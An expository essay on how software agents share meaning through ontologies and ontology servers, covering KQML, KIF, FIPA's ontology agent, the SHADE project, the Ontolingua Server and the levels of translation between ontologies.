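# Shared vocabularies and ontology servers in agent communication: benefits, bottlenecks and points of control

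## What two agents must share to understand each other

Software agents are programs that act for a user or owner and exchange messages with other programs. Most new ones run on large language models. When different people build the agents, a message can arrive intact and still be misunderstood, because the sender and receiver attach different meanings to the same word or use different words for the same thing. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed that such agents share an ontology, which is an explicit, machine-readable definition of the concepts in a domain and the relations and rules between them. An ontology server stores these definitions and lets people or agents look them up.

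*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a temperature transmitter that has three names. It is on a reflow soldering line, where heat melts solder to fix components onto circuit boards. The process engineers call it TT-4201, and the controller that runs the line reads it at the input address %IW64. The manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks production, monitors it as ReflowZone4 and compares its readings with quality limits. The three engineering teams that use these names have never agreed on a common scheme.

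Suppose an agent receives all three data streams and a manager asks whether the station is running within specification. In Chethan's account, the agent answers fluently because its underlying model has learned what the quality metrics and standards are, but it assumes the three names refer to three different sensors and reasons about each separately. It could even treat three matching readings as independent confirmation, although one faulty transmitter would produce all three.

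### Transport, format and meaning

To understand each other, two agents must share a transport that carries messages between them, a format that lets the receiver parse each message, and the meaning of its contents. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent protocols along these lines and gives the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. Current protocols deliver the instruction and parse it correctly, but most have no built-in way for the receiving agent to ask which Springfield is meant.

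Better format checking does not close the gap, because it only compares a message with a rule about its shape. If the rule requires text in the destination field, "Springfield" passes. Designers can tighten the rule by replacing free text with a list of permitted values, which catches invented names. Chethan's factory software, for example, accepts only a given plant's station identifiers, such as S1 to S6. But S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace configuration and the tablet compression station in the pharmaceutical one, so two agents with different configurations could exchange "S4" indefinitely without a validation error.

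Yuan and colleagues scored 18 protocols on nine features, working mainly from the official specifications rather than running systems. Support was generally strong for transport and message schemas but sparse for clarifying a request, keeping a shared context and verifying an interpretation. They found no explicit support for any of those last three in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's widely used standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server can offer a tool named book_flight and describe its inputs exactly without specifying whether a held but unpaid seat counts as a booking. In practice, developers settle this in prompts and wrapper code, which the developers of other agents may never see.

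### One message, field by field

The following message is an invented, slightly simplified example. It follows the structure in FIPA (2002), a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities.

```
(inform
  :sender    line-monitor
  :receiver  quality-agent
  :content   "(= (temperature ReflowZone4) 243)"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  reflow-line)
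```

The first word is the performative, which names the kind of act the sender is performing. "Inform" means that the sender intends the receiver to believe the content, which a querying performative would turn into a question. The performative is the only field the standard requires. The next two fields identify the sender and receiver, although a sender may omit its name to stay anonymous.

The content field holds the substance of the message, and the language field names the content language, meaning the grammar in which to read that substance. With these two the receiver can work out that the message sets some quantity equal to 243. It cannot work out which quantity. The number might be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, it might describe the air in the oven or the surface of the board, and it might be one reading or the average of several. The ontology field names the definitions that ought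 to answer these questions. (KQML, the earlier message language that Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, set out, has the same two fields.)

Naming an ontology in a message does not ensure that both agents have it. FIPA's standard warns that sender and receiver may interpret a referring expression differently, and it lets the sender omit the ontology field when the agents' community already understands which ontology applies. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, dismissing the field as a mere label with no mechanism behind it for agents that lack an identical ontology. This is slightly unfair, because FIPA's experimental specification for an ontology service (2001) includes a procedure for two agents to look for an ontology they both know, and a way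 to request translations. It concedes, however, that both tasks are very difficult in general and sometimes impossible.

Newer formats have dropped the ontology field. Google Cloud's *Message*, a reference page for messages in the style of Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), lists identifiers for the message, its context and its task, as well as a role, content, metadata and extensions, but no performative or ontology. A developer could name an ontology in the metadata, but the format does not require it. However, A2A is one of the few protocols that Yuan and colleagues credit with explicit support for clarification, so its agents can ask each other what a request means.

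### From a list of names to an ontology

People use "vocabulary", "taxonomy", "schema" and "ontology" loosely, and the soldering line helps to keep them apart.

A shared vocabulary is a set of terms that several agents have agreed to use in the same sense. If all three teams agreed to write ReflowZone4, the agent could match their entries, but the teams would have to relabel the engineering drawings and the controller program. A taxonomy adds classes and subclasses. For example, it can record that TT-4201 is a temperature transmitter and that a temperature transmitter is an instrument. An agent can then find every instrument on the line, but it still cannot tell that three of its entries belong together because, as Chethan points out, each name sits in a separate hierarchy.

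A schema specifies the form of a record. It might require every reading to have a number, a time and a unit from a fixed list, so that software could reject a reading without a unit. But the software would still accept the same reading three times under three different names.

An ontology adds the relations and rules. For the transmitter, it would record that all three names lead to one device, which station the device serves, and what follows when a reading goes out of range (on some lines, a formal non-conformance report). It is safer to link the three names to one shared signal than to declare them identical, because TT-4201 is a device, %IW64 is the place in the controller's memory where its reading arrives, and ReflowZone4 is a monitored quantity. If the ontology declared them identical, an agent could interpret "replace TT-4201" as an order to replace the monitored quantity.

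The standard definition comes from Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*: an ontology is "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of some part of the world, made up of the things that people presume to exist there and the relationships among them. To specify it, an author gives each term a description for human readers and, where possible, logical axioms that limit how programs may use it. One of Gruber's examples defines what it means for two parts of a machine to connect:

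C(a, b) → M(a) ∧ M(b) ∧ ¬P(a, b) ∧ ¬P(b, a), for every a and b

Here C stands for "connects to", M for "is a component" and P for "is a part of". The axiom means that if one thing connects to another, both are components and neither is a part of the other. Suppose a message states that a transmitter connects to an oven, but the receiver has already recorded the transmitter as a part of that oven. The message is correctly formatted, but a program with access to the axiom can detect the contradiction.

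An agent "commits" to an ontology, in Gruber's term, when its observable actions are logically consistent with the ontology's definitions. It may store its own knowledge in any form. Commitment guarantees only consistency, so an agent that uses "temperature" correctly may still be unable to answer a question about temperature. Gruber adds in a footnote that it is really the programmers who commit. This matters for agents built on language models, whose programmers have much less control over how the model uses a word.

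Critics have complained that the definition is too broad, since it seems to cover everything from a glossary to a full logical theory. In *Ontology*, Gruber (2009) accepts that it is broad but argues that a database with one table and one column is still a relational database, and that something is an ontology because of how it is used. That seems a reasonable defence of the word, but it means that two "ontologies" can differ enormously in what they let a machine do. Chethan's is a Python file of 45 named constants with no logical axioms. A factory engineer can write such a file in hours once the facts are to hand, and software can check a station name against it almost instantly, but cannot use it to find contradictions as it can with the axiom above.

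### Servers, translators, matchmakers and brokers

Many agents have no explicit ontology because their programmers built the meanings into the code. *Ontologies for Agents* (Obitko, 2007) observes that this makes it hard to connect them to agents not designed to work with them. In an open system, where agents built by different people meet, the definitions have to be explicit and agents need a standard way to access them. Somebody therefore has to run a service that provides the definitions, and these services differ considerably in how much of the agents' communication passes through them.

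| Service | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology server that agents only consult | The terms that an agent looks up | The definitions it gives out |
| Translator | The terms or messages it converts | Their wording, and so possibly their meaning |
| Matchmaker | Providers' advertisements and the requester's request | Which providers the requester learns of, and in what order |
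| Broker | The request, the provider's answer and both identities | The choice of provider, the request and the answer |

Stanford's Ontolingua Server is an early example of a service for consulting ontologies. It let scattered groups publish, browse and edit ontologies over the web, according to UMBC's *Ontologies for Knowledge Sharing*, a university reading list. FIPA's ontology service puts a dedicated "ontology agent" in front of such servers. In FIPA's example, the agent of a farmer whose citrus trees are ill asks a picture library for images of diseased citrus. The library's agent finds nothing under "citrus", asks the ontology agent for kinds of citrus, learns that oranges and lemons qualify, and sends pictures of those. The ontology agent never handles the pictures or the farmer's original message, but it affects the result, since a definition that left out lemons would have excluded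 the pictures of lemons.

A translator works from mappings, which are statements that a term in one ontology corresponds to a term in another. In another of FIPA's scenarios, an aircraft manufacturer's database lists what a part is called under "name" and an operator's database lists it under "nomenclature", so an agent requests the equivalent term before sending its query. The agent can inspect this translation before using it, but it loses that chance when the translator sits in the path of the messages. *Usage Scenario*, by McDermott, Dou and Qi, describes an intermediary trying to connect two agents whose ontologies overlap only in part, so that a message may contain symbols the recipient does not expect. If the intermediary rewrites the message on the way, the recipient sees only the new version.

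Matchmakers and brokers address a different problem, which is finding an agent to do the job. *Brokering and Matchmaking for Coordination of Agent Societies*, by Klusch and Sycara, describes how each works. Providers first advertise their capabilities to the service, which stores the advertisements in a registry. A matchmaker compares a request with the advertisements and returns a ranked list, and the requester then contacts a provider directly. A broker chooses the provider itself, passes on the request and returns the result, so neither party needs to know who the other is. This can protect privacy, but every exchange depends on the broker staying online and behaving properly. A matchmaker's failure does less harm because agents that have already found each other can keep communicating.

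The labels in this literature are unreliable. InfoSleuth, an early system for gathering information from many databases, called its matchmakers "broker agents". The term "mediator" is even less reliable. Klusch and Sycara use it only for a service that merges several sources into one consistent model, but its wider and more useful sense covers any party that translates, routes or interprets messages between agents. One service can also combine several of these roles. For example, a broker that translates has the powers listed in two rows of the table.

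### Four positions

There are four main views on how agents should establish shared meanings. The first is that communities should agree on one vocabulary before their agents talk, and build every agent to use it. The second is that each agent should keep its own terms while a central service translates between them. The third is that agents should settle meanings between themselves, by asking questions and correcting misunderstandings as they arise. The fourth is that agents should use natural language, because language models already understand ordinary words well enough to need no shared ontology. The field has been moving toward the fourth view. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift over three decades from meaning secured by the agents' platform, to meaning written into data, to meaning supplied by a trained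 model.

The approaches differ in how they handle a term that the receiver finds ambiguous. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a request for a flight to New York, where the receiving agent can guess an airport, ask, or refuse. An agreed vocabulary is meant to prevent the ambiguity, for instance by requiring an airport code. With a central service, the agent can ask a third party, and with negotiation, it asks the sender. Relying on natural language largely means trusting the model to guess correctly or to notice when it needs to ask.

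Whether that bet succeeds is partly an empirical question, as is the value of the alternative. Gruber called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis, and left open how groups of people would come to agree on one. A central service raises further questions about how much delay and risk of failure it adds, what it could do to agents that cannot check its work, and who may change a definition that others depend on. The last question already arises on the soldering line. Chethan notes that each plant could keep its own mappings between sensor names or the company could impose a single set on every site, and recommends starting with the plants.

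## The case for one vocabulary agreed in advance

The researchers who first made this case wanted to stop repeating work. Around 1990, a program that diagnosed faults or gave medical advice needed a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules that software can reason with, and its developers usually wrote one from scratch. As a result, according to *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (Neches, Fikes and colleagues, 1991), most systems stayed small or medium-sized, and a team that built several in one field had to describe much of that field again for each. When collaborators at Stanford compared their systems, they found that several modelled mechanical devices using the same concepts (modules, ports and connections) but with slightly different names and formalisms.

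Ambitious systems need more knowledge than one team can write down, so teams must build on each other's work. But two knowledge bases can be combined only if their ontologies are consistent, and systems that stay separate but query each other face much the same problem. It therefore helps to agree on the terms first. Neches and colleagues suggested a common ontology of electromechanical devices for two existing programs. One worked out how design changes would affect logistics, and the other produced multimedia maintenance instructions. The programs needed to store and process their knowledge quite differently, but both had to describe the same devices.

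Neches and colleagues accepted some differences between ontologies because they reflect the different purposes of the systems. Other differences are accidental, such as when developers linked a class to its parent with "Isa", "AKO", "Subsumes" or "Parent" but meant the same relation. The case for agreement is strongest for accidental differences, because nobody loses much by giving them up.

### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

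The 1991 paper was the manifesto of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and other American sponsors. The paper identified four obstacles, and the programme had a working group for each.

| Obstacle | Working group | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write knowledge in different formal languages | Interlingua | An intermediate language, the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF) |
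| Dialects of one language differ needlessly | Knowledge Representation System Specification | A common core for each family of languages |
| Systems have no agreed way to query each other | External Interfaces | A message language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) |
| Systems organize the same subject under different terms | Shared, Reusable Knowledge Bases | Common ontologies |

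The important products for communication between agents were KQML, KIF and the ontologies. Labrou and Finin describe them as three mostly independent layers in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*. KQML expresses the sender's attitude to a statement, such as asserting it or asking about it. KIF expresses the statement itself, and an ontology supplies its vocabulary. Developers can therefore replace KIF with another content language without changing the other two layers.

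KIF is a version of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", in a notation that machines can read. As UMBC's *Knowledge Sharing Effort* explains, the meaning of a KIF expression does not depend on the program that processes it. In practice, KIF is attractive because it reduces the number of translators needed. If n systems use n different languages, translating directly between every pair in both directions takes n(n − 1) translators. With KIF as an intermediate language, each language needs one translator into KIF and one out of it, or 2n in total. For ten languages, that is 20 translators instead of 90. *Agent Communication Languages*, a conference tutorial by Labrou and Finin (2000), describes this as a reduction from the order of n² to the order of n.

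The idea met resistance immediately. The issue of *AI Magazine* that published the manifesto (Vol. 12, No. 3, 1991) also published Matthew Ginsberg's "Knowledge Interchange Format: the KIF of Death". *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) cites Ginsberg for the strong view that it was too early to standardize on any language for representing knowledge. KQML works however that dispute is resolved, because a sender may write the content in any language that the receiver can read or translate.

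### A question and its answer in KQML

The next message is an invented example. Its vocabulary comes from SHADE, an engineering project that used all three layers.

```
(ask-one
  :sender      controls-agent
  :receiver    dynamics-agent
  :reply-with  q7
  :content     "(= (diameter shaft-a) ?d)"
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    physical-quantities)
```

Most of the fields work as they do in FIPA's message. Here the content is in KIF, and the ontology defines terms such as "quantity" and "inch". The performative "ask-one" means that the sender wants a single answer, and "reply-with" gives the question a label so that the sender can recognize the answer. The question mark in the content marks "?d" as a blank to be filled in with the diameter of shaft A. The dynamics agent would answer with the performative "tell", repeat the label q7 in a field named "in-reply-to", and write in the content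 that the diameter equals 3.6 inches.

The software that delivers KQML messages only needs to find where the content ends and never interprets it. It can still choose a recipient from the language and ontology fields, so an agent that does not know whom to ask can send a question about physical quantities without naming a recipient.

Changing the performative changes how the answers arrive. "Ask-all" requests every answer in one reply, and "stream-all" requests them one at a time. If the sender wraps the question in "subscribe", it receives a new answer whenever the value changes. This helps an engineer whose calculations depend on a part that someone else is still designing. KQML reserves about two dozen performatives. An agent may support only one or two of them, and a community may add its own, but developers must give any reserved performative they implement its standard behaviour.

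Agents use some performatives to find a partner. They send these to a facilitator, an agent that keeps a registry of other agents and forwards messages. The dynamics agent would first send an "advertise" message containing a pattern for the questions it will accept. The controls agent could then use the facilitator in three ways.

| Performative | What the facilitator does | How the answer arrives |
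|---|---|---|
| recommend | Returns the name of a suitable agent | The asker contacts that agent and receives the answer from it |
| recruit | Forwards the question to a suitable agent | That agent replies directly to the asker |
| broker | Forwards the question and waits for the answer | The facilitator passes the answer back |

The choice between "recruit" and "broker" matters much more for a subscription than for a single question, because a recruited agent sends each update straight to the subscriber, while a broker has to handle every one. In all three cases the facilitator compares one agent's request with another's advertisement. This adds to the case for a common vocabulary, since two agents that describe the same service in different terms may never find each other.

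### Agreeing on terms without sharing beliefs

Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, argues that agents can share a vocabulary for asking and telling without sharing a knowledge base. Committing to a common ontology, in his sense, requires only consistency with its definitions. An agent must not give the radius when it reports the diameter of shaft A, but it is not required to know the diameter. The agents' developers have to agree on what "diameter" means, which is far easier than agreeing on everything their agents believe about shafts.

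Gruber proposes five criteria for a shared ontology, and most of them limit how much the agents must agree on. The definitions should be clear and coherent. Later users should be able to add terms without revising the old ones. The ontology should avoid choices made only to suit one program's way of storing data, and it should make no more claims about the world than the agents need in order to communicate.

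He shows what this means by criticizing his own first attempt to define a physical quantity. It paired a number in a particular computer format, double-precision floating point, with one of seven units: the metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela. The number format has nothing to do with what a quantity is, and the fixed list of units excludes anyone who works in inches. In the revised definition, a quantity has a magnitude and a unit of measure, which the ontology defines separately. All real numbers count as magnitudes, but the definition allows other kinds, so a later author can add vectors. Engineers who prefer different units can commit to this version and keep using them, as long as somebody defines how the units relate.

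Labrou and Finin's tutorial uses the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 to show why such agreements matter. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used metric units in the software that controlled the thrusters, while the contractor, Lockheed Martin, used imperial units. The spacecraft arrived at an altitude of about 60 km instead of the planned 140 km and burned up in the Martian atmosphere. The loss is good evidence that programs should not exchange numbers without units, but weaker evidence for ontologies, because a simple schema with a compulsory unit field could have exposed the mismatch.

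### SHADE and the robot arm

SHADE (Shared Dependency Engineering) applied these ideas to teams that design a product together. *SHADE* (Kuokka, McGuire and colleagues, 1993) describes engineers whose software tools could not exchange information. Sometimes a tool's only output was on paper, which one department posted or faxed to another for somebody to retype. By then the design might have changed. Lockheed, Stanford and Enterprise Integration Technologies ran the project jointly, aiming to have each tool notify the others of changes that affected them.

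Much of a design interests only one specialist, so the SHADE team's common ontology had to cover just the parts where specialists' concerns overlap, rather than everything every tool knew. The ontology could also start out crude and improve. At first a tool might record only that one object depends on another in some way. Later the developers could replace this with an equation, and eventually with an explanation of what causes what.

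The ontology of physical quantities shows the benefit of the more detailed stages. It defines the inch as a unit of measure with the dimension of length. Once one tool has recorded the diameter of shaft A as 3.6 inches, another can request the magnitude in feet and get 0.3 without assuming a unit. Software can also detect an equation that adds a length to a time.

A common vocabulary also made matchmaking more feasible. Suppose several simulation programs can each calculate values for some parts of a design. Without a classification of components, a program must either advertise that it can simulate everything, which is false, or list every part by name. Such a list takes a long time to write and goes out of date with the next design. With a common classification, the program can advertise the types of component it handles, and a matchmaker can work out whether a particular part belongs to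 one of them.

The project's first application was the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed (PACT). Teams at Lockheed, Stanford, Enterprise Integration Technologies and Hewlett-Packard connected four existing tools to design and redesign a robot arm that moves in a plane. The tools covered the arm's control software, its mechanics, its circuitry, and its sensors and power system. The developers first chose design tasks that isolated tools could not manage and identified the information the tools would need to exchange. They then agreed informally on its meaning, wrapped each tool in software that made it an agent, and wrote the ontologies out in KIF as the experiments went on. The agents used KQML to express their attitudes to the content. For instance, the mechanics tool subscribed to the choice of motor so that it could assess the effects when another team changed the motor.

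PACT showed that four independently built systems could exchange information as if they shared a knowledge base, although most of the knowledge stayed in each tool's own format. The test was favourable because the developers were collaborators who could settle disagreements by talking to each other, so the result is weak evidence about agents whose developers have never met. Kuokka and colleagues report no comparison with the same tools joined by ordinary custom interfaces. PACT had none of the planned matchmaking or content-based routing, so the teams had to build that intelligence into every tool's wrapper, which made the wrappers laborious to write.

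### Building ontologies together on the Ontolingua Server

The PACT teams could meet to agree on their terms. Stanford opened the Ontolingua Server to the public in February 1995 for people who could not meet. *The Ontolingua Server*, by Farquhar, Fikes and Rice, gives the example of an ontology of therapeutic drugs. No single expert knows enough to write it, and the hospitals, insurers and government agencies that would use it need to examine it before they do.

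The server let such a group work through ordinary web browsers. An ontology's owner could give a group permission to read or edit it, and several members could then work on it in the same session. The server showed each member what the others had added, deleted or modified, but because of the web technology of the time, these updates appeared only when the member loaded another page. Users could also compare two versions and check for undefined terms or violated constraints. Authors could submit a finished ontology for approval and publication in a common library.

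The library let users build a new ontology from existing ones. Formally, including ontology A in ontology B means adding A's axioms to B's. But two authors may use the same name for different things. An ontology of university science courses, for example, might include one ontology of chemistry and another of academic life, both of which define "test". The server kept the two meanings distinct by tying each symbol to the ontology that defined it, as in "test@chemistry" and "test@academics". Users could also rename a term locally, writing "car" for what the vehicles ontology called "auto", so they could keep some of their own words and still share the definitions.

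Agents could consult the server while they ran. T-Helper, a medical record system for HIV patients, used it to help decide who was eligible for clinical trials. If a trial's rules mentioned antiretroviral drugs, T-Helper could check on the server whether a patient's medicine was one.

By the spring of 1996 the server had more than 1,000 registered users and had logged 734,000 requests, about a fifth of them from the Stanford laboratory that ran it. It had been available 99.89% of the time since its public launch. Users had built one ontology entirely on the server, with more than 140 definitions for a technical standard on connecting software tools. The server also held a medical terminology of over 2,000 definitions, imported from an existing project.

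These figures show that the server worked and that people were curious about it, but not that it helped groups to agree. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that only a small percentage of those who tried it became regular users, and that they had not formally studied its effect on collaboration. The server's privacy policy and design also limited what they could learn from its logs.

### What it means to "inform"

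Even if two agents agree on what "diameter" means, they might disagree about what it means to tell another agent something. KQML initially had only an informal and partial account of its performatives. Kuokka and colleagues pointed out that it contained no rule of honesty, so an agent could assert a statement without any grounds to believe it.

FIPA's message language, which looks almost identical to KQML on the page, came with a formal definition of every message type. These definitions refer to the mental states of the agents, especially their beliefs and intentions. According to Labrou and Finin, when agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, the following condition must hold:

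B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j has a definite belief about φ, either that it is true or that it is false, and Uif_j φ means that j has an uncertain opinion about it. The sender must therefore believe what it says and must not believe that the receiver already has a view. The intended effect, B_j φ, is that the receiver comes to believe φ too, but the standard does not guarantee this, and a suspicious receiver is free to ignore the message.

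Such a definition is appealing because it extends the advance agreement from the terms to the messages themselves. A receiver that knows the rule can infer something about the sender from a message's arrival, and a sender can plan which message will produce the belief it wants. But agreement on these definitions was hard to reach. Labrou and Finin had written their own formal account of KQML, in which an agent may "tell" another something only if it knows that the other wants to know it. An agent that volunteers information would need a new performative, which they suggested calling "proactive-tell". They concluded that the message types of the two languages could not, in general, be translated completely and accurately.

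Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, raised a more basic objection in 1998. An outsider can observe an agent's messages but not its beliefs. Many programs have no component that stores "beliefs", so even someone with access to the code may be unable to tell whether an agent that said it was raining believed it. If an exchange goes wrong, nobody can establish which agent broke the standard. Singh also thought that the conditions ruled out sensible messages. For example, an agent that repeats the agreed price to close a deal after negotiating violates FIPA's condition for "inform", because it believes that the other agent already knows the price.

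Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. As Chopra, Artikis and colleagues explain in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about a result if a condition holds. For example, a merchant who offers goods to a customer becomes committed to deliver them if the customer pays. Anyone with a record of the offer, the payment and the missing delivery can see that the merchant broke the commitment, regardless of whether the merchant's software "intended" to deliver.

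I find no way around this for agents with different owners, and the field came to a similar view.

Nine researchers who disagreed about much else concluded in the 2011 paper that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open settings and that meanings there must be based on social concepts such as commitment.

Agents can disagree about commitments when messages cross in transit. A customer may conclude that the merchant owes a delivery while the merchant, having seen the messages in a different order, concludes that it owes nothing. Two of the nine, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, doubted that a theory of communication could be based on commitment alone. Agents that use commitments also still need common terms. If the merchant counts goods as delivered when they leave the warehouse and the customer counts them as delivered when they arrive, both can read the same record and disagree about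 whether the merchant met its commitment.

### What the builders needed

Developers mostly ignored these definitions while theorists argued over them. Labrou and Finin, who had written one of the formal accounts, reported that experience suggested "semantics is the least important concern when one actually builds an agent system".

The logics of belief and intention used to define messages such as "tell" and "inform" are often impossible to compute or have no efficient implementation, so programmers fall back on an intuitive sense of what those messages should do. In practice, "using KQML" had come to mean that a system could read and write correctly formed messages and queue them for delivery. Developers had no common way to name agents and no running service with which a new agent could register, so each project wrote its own. Small differences between these conventions often prevented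 two systems from working together even when both used the same message language.

KQML worked well enough where systems did share the software. Lockheed Martin's *Intelligent Agent Integration Technology* (1998), a final report to DARPA, describes a demonstration that connected agents at three sites over the internet to plan military transport. In an earlier use, Lockheed Martin measured round trips of 50 milliseconds, as fast as the standard method for remote calls between programs in the same language.

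Labrou and Finin favoured agreeing in advance on how agents behave in a conversation, meaning the sequence of messages expected in a task such as an auction. Outsiders can see whether an agent follows the sequence, and a programmer can implement it without a theory of belief.

Their complaint is about words like "tell" and does little to weaken the case for common domain terms. A programmer's intuition about what "tell" means is usually good enough, but a programmer can't work out by intuition whether an unlabelled 3.6 is in inches or centimetres.

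The Effort's leaders never relied on a single vocabulary for everything, either. Neches and colleagues contrasted their plan with Cyc, a project to build one enormous base of common-sense knowledge to underlie all applications. They preferred small ontologies that specialized communities would write for themselves and might merge over time. They doubted that standard vocabularies would be enough on their own, and left open how a group should reach consensus and maintain it as its needs changed. Singh went further in 2011, urging researchers to give up on a general-purpose message language because each community would develop its own standards. An agent that works across communities then needs a mapping between their terms, however carefully each community has defined its own.

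## The case for a central service that translates

A central service can greatly reduce the number of those mappings that developers have to write. As with KIF, ten vocabularies need 90 one-way translators if developers join every pair directly, but only 20 if they translate each one into and out of a central vocabulary, or hub.

A hub saves more translators as the number of vocabularies grows. An eleventh vocabulary would need 20 new translators in the direct arrangement but only two with a hub. If one of the original ten communities revises its terms, developers have to check 18 direct translators or two hub ones. But a hub does not always reduce the number of translators. Three vocabularies need six either way, and if only eight pairs among the ten ever communicate, direct translation needs 16 translators, fewer than the hub's 20. A change to the hub's own terms can also affect all 20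 of its translators.

The count assumes that the hub vocabulary can convey everything expressed in the others. KIF could leave the choice of terms to each ontology, but a hub vocabulary has to supply a term for every distinction its users want to pass on. If a term is missing, the message will lose part of its meaning even if both translators are flawless.

Supporters of a central service accept that vocabularies will keep differing, often because existing systems are expensive to change. Pitts and Fowler (2001), in *InfoSleuth*, describe American agencies that wanted to share environmental data without paying to redesign their databases or maintain duplicates. Some differences are also worth keeping. A vocabulary simple enough for everyone may leave out distinctions that only specialists make, so a specialist's agent that has to use it cannot express some of its information.

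### The ontology agent

FIPA's ontology agent can do more than look up kinds of citrus. The specification lists five services that it may offer:

- finding public ontologies
- maintaining ontologies, which includes storing and editing them
- translating expressions between ontologies or content languages
- answering questions about how terms or ontologies relate
- helping two agents to identify an ontology they can share.

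A group of agents doesn't need an ontology agent, and an ontology agent need not provide all five services. But it must be able to communicate about each service, even if only to reply that it cannot provide it.

*Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service*, by Suguri, Kodama and colleagues, describes the ontology agent as basically a wrapper around Open Knowledge Base Connectivity (OKBC), a programming interface that already linked applications to several kinds of knowledge server, including Ontolingua. Other agents send the ontology agent ordinary FIPA messages without needing information about which server holds a definition.

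A translation can change values as well as words. In FIPA's example, a client asks for an American statement about today's weather in Italian terms:

```
(temperature today (F 50))   →   (temperatura oggi (C 10))
```

To ask for this, the client must share some vocabulary with the ontology agent. FIPA therefore requires agents to discuss ontologies using a "meta-ontology", taken from OKBC, which defines terms such as "class", "instance of" and "subclass of". With a central translator, agents don't have to agree in advance on the vocabulary of a subject such as fruit, but they still have to agree on these basic terms.

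Other agents find the ontology agent through the directory facilitator, FIPA's yellow pages. The ontology agent's entry lists the ontologies it supports, with their subject areas and formal languages. The entry can also list the translations the agent offers, with the source, target and level of quality of each. In FIPA's sample entry, the agent offers to translate a product ontology into an Italian one without loss, and an ontology of network services into the product ontology with some loss. The directory does not guarantee that its entries are accurate.

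Translation comes last in FIPA's list of ways for two agents to understand each other. Agent A can first send agent B a request in A's own ontology. If B does not support that ontology, it replies "not-understood". A can then search the directory for another agent that offers the same service and supports A's ontology, which FIPA considers the simplest alternative and probably the most common. If A has to deal with B specifically, it can ask the ontology agent whether its ontology is the same as one of B's under another name, or is part of one. If that fails, A can look for a translator.

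One of FIPA's scenarios shows how a lookup can make translation unnecessary. A merchant's agent sends a call for proposals that uses a wholesale ontology the customer's agent doesn't support. The customer's agent asks the ontology agent about the wholesale ontology and learns that it extends a basic sales ontology, which the customer's agent supports. It then asks the merchant's agent to use the basic ontology, and the two agents talk directly from then on.

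The ontology agent may refuse any request. It can explain that a definition is read-only, or that a change would make the ontology inconsistent. In one example, a client asks it to record that a whale is a fish and receives the answer "unauthorised". The agent needs to be able to refuse edits, because nobody could rely on definitions that any client could rewrite. But it may also refuse lookups and translations, so an operator could shut out a rival's agents.

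Clients with permission to edit can group their changes so that all take effect or none do. For example, to reclassify whales, a client has to remove the statement that they are fish and add one that they are mammals. Without grouping, another agent might consult the ontology between the two steps and find that whales belong to neither class.

Suguri and colleagues built everything in the specification except the translation action. They tested it with a demonstration shopping service that combined several databases with different schemas. The test supports the claim that agents can look up and edit definitions through a central service, but it does not show that such a service can translate.

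### How closely two ontologies match

Before an agent requests a translation, it must check whether one ontology can be translated into the other. It can ask the ontology agent, which answers with one of the six relationships that FIPA defines between ontologies.

| Relationship of A to B | Definition | FIPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A contains all of B's terms and preserves the relations between them | B divides fruit into apples, lemons and oranges; A inserts "citrus" between fruit and the last two |
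| Identical | A and B have the same terms, axioms and formal language | Two mirror copies of a file, perhaps with different names |
| Equivalent | A and B have the same terms and axioms but may use different formal languages | The same ontology in Ontolingua and in XML |
| Strongly translatable | Every term in A has a counterpart in B, and translation causes no loss or contradiction | An English ontology with lemons, oranges, apples and pears, into a French one that has these and *pamplemousse* (grapefruit) |
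| Weakly translatable | Translation may lose information but causes no contradiction | That French ontology into a simpler English one with only lemons, oranges and apples |
| Approximately translatable | Translation may lose information and cause contradictions | "Coriander" in Chinese cooking into "coriander" in European cooking |

An extension is safe for agents that know only the smaller ontology. If someone inserts "citrus" between "lemon" and "fruit", a lemon is still a fruit.

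In the coriander example, the Chinese ontology classifies the plant as a sort of parsley because cooks use its leaves, while the European one classifies it as a sort of pepper because cooks use its seeds. Translating one term as the other is useful because both refer to the same plant, but what an agent knows about coriander in one ontology may be false in the other. For example, an instruction to chop it finely makes sense only for the leaves.

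Some levels imply others. Identical ontologies are also equivalent, and equivalent ontologies are strongly translatable in both directions. Strong translatability implies weak, which implies approximate. The software that Suguri and colleagues wrote follows these implications through any number of steps, so a designer who declares two ontologies identical does not have to declare the levels that follow from that.

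Strong translatability may hold in only one direction. The English ontology in the table translates into French without loss, but the French ontology does not translate fully into English, because the English one has no counterpart for *pamplemousse*. An agent's questions could therefore be translated without loss while the answers it receives lose information.

Even the strong example works only if the lists of fruit are open-ended. FIPA writes that in the English ontology a citrus "is either a Lemon or an Orange". An agent that took this list as complete could infer that any citrus other than a lemon is an orange. An agent making the same inference in the French ontology would classify a grapefruit as an orange. Whether a translation is safe thus depends partly on how the receiving agent reasons.

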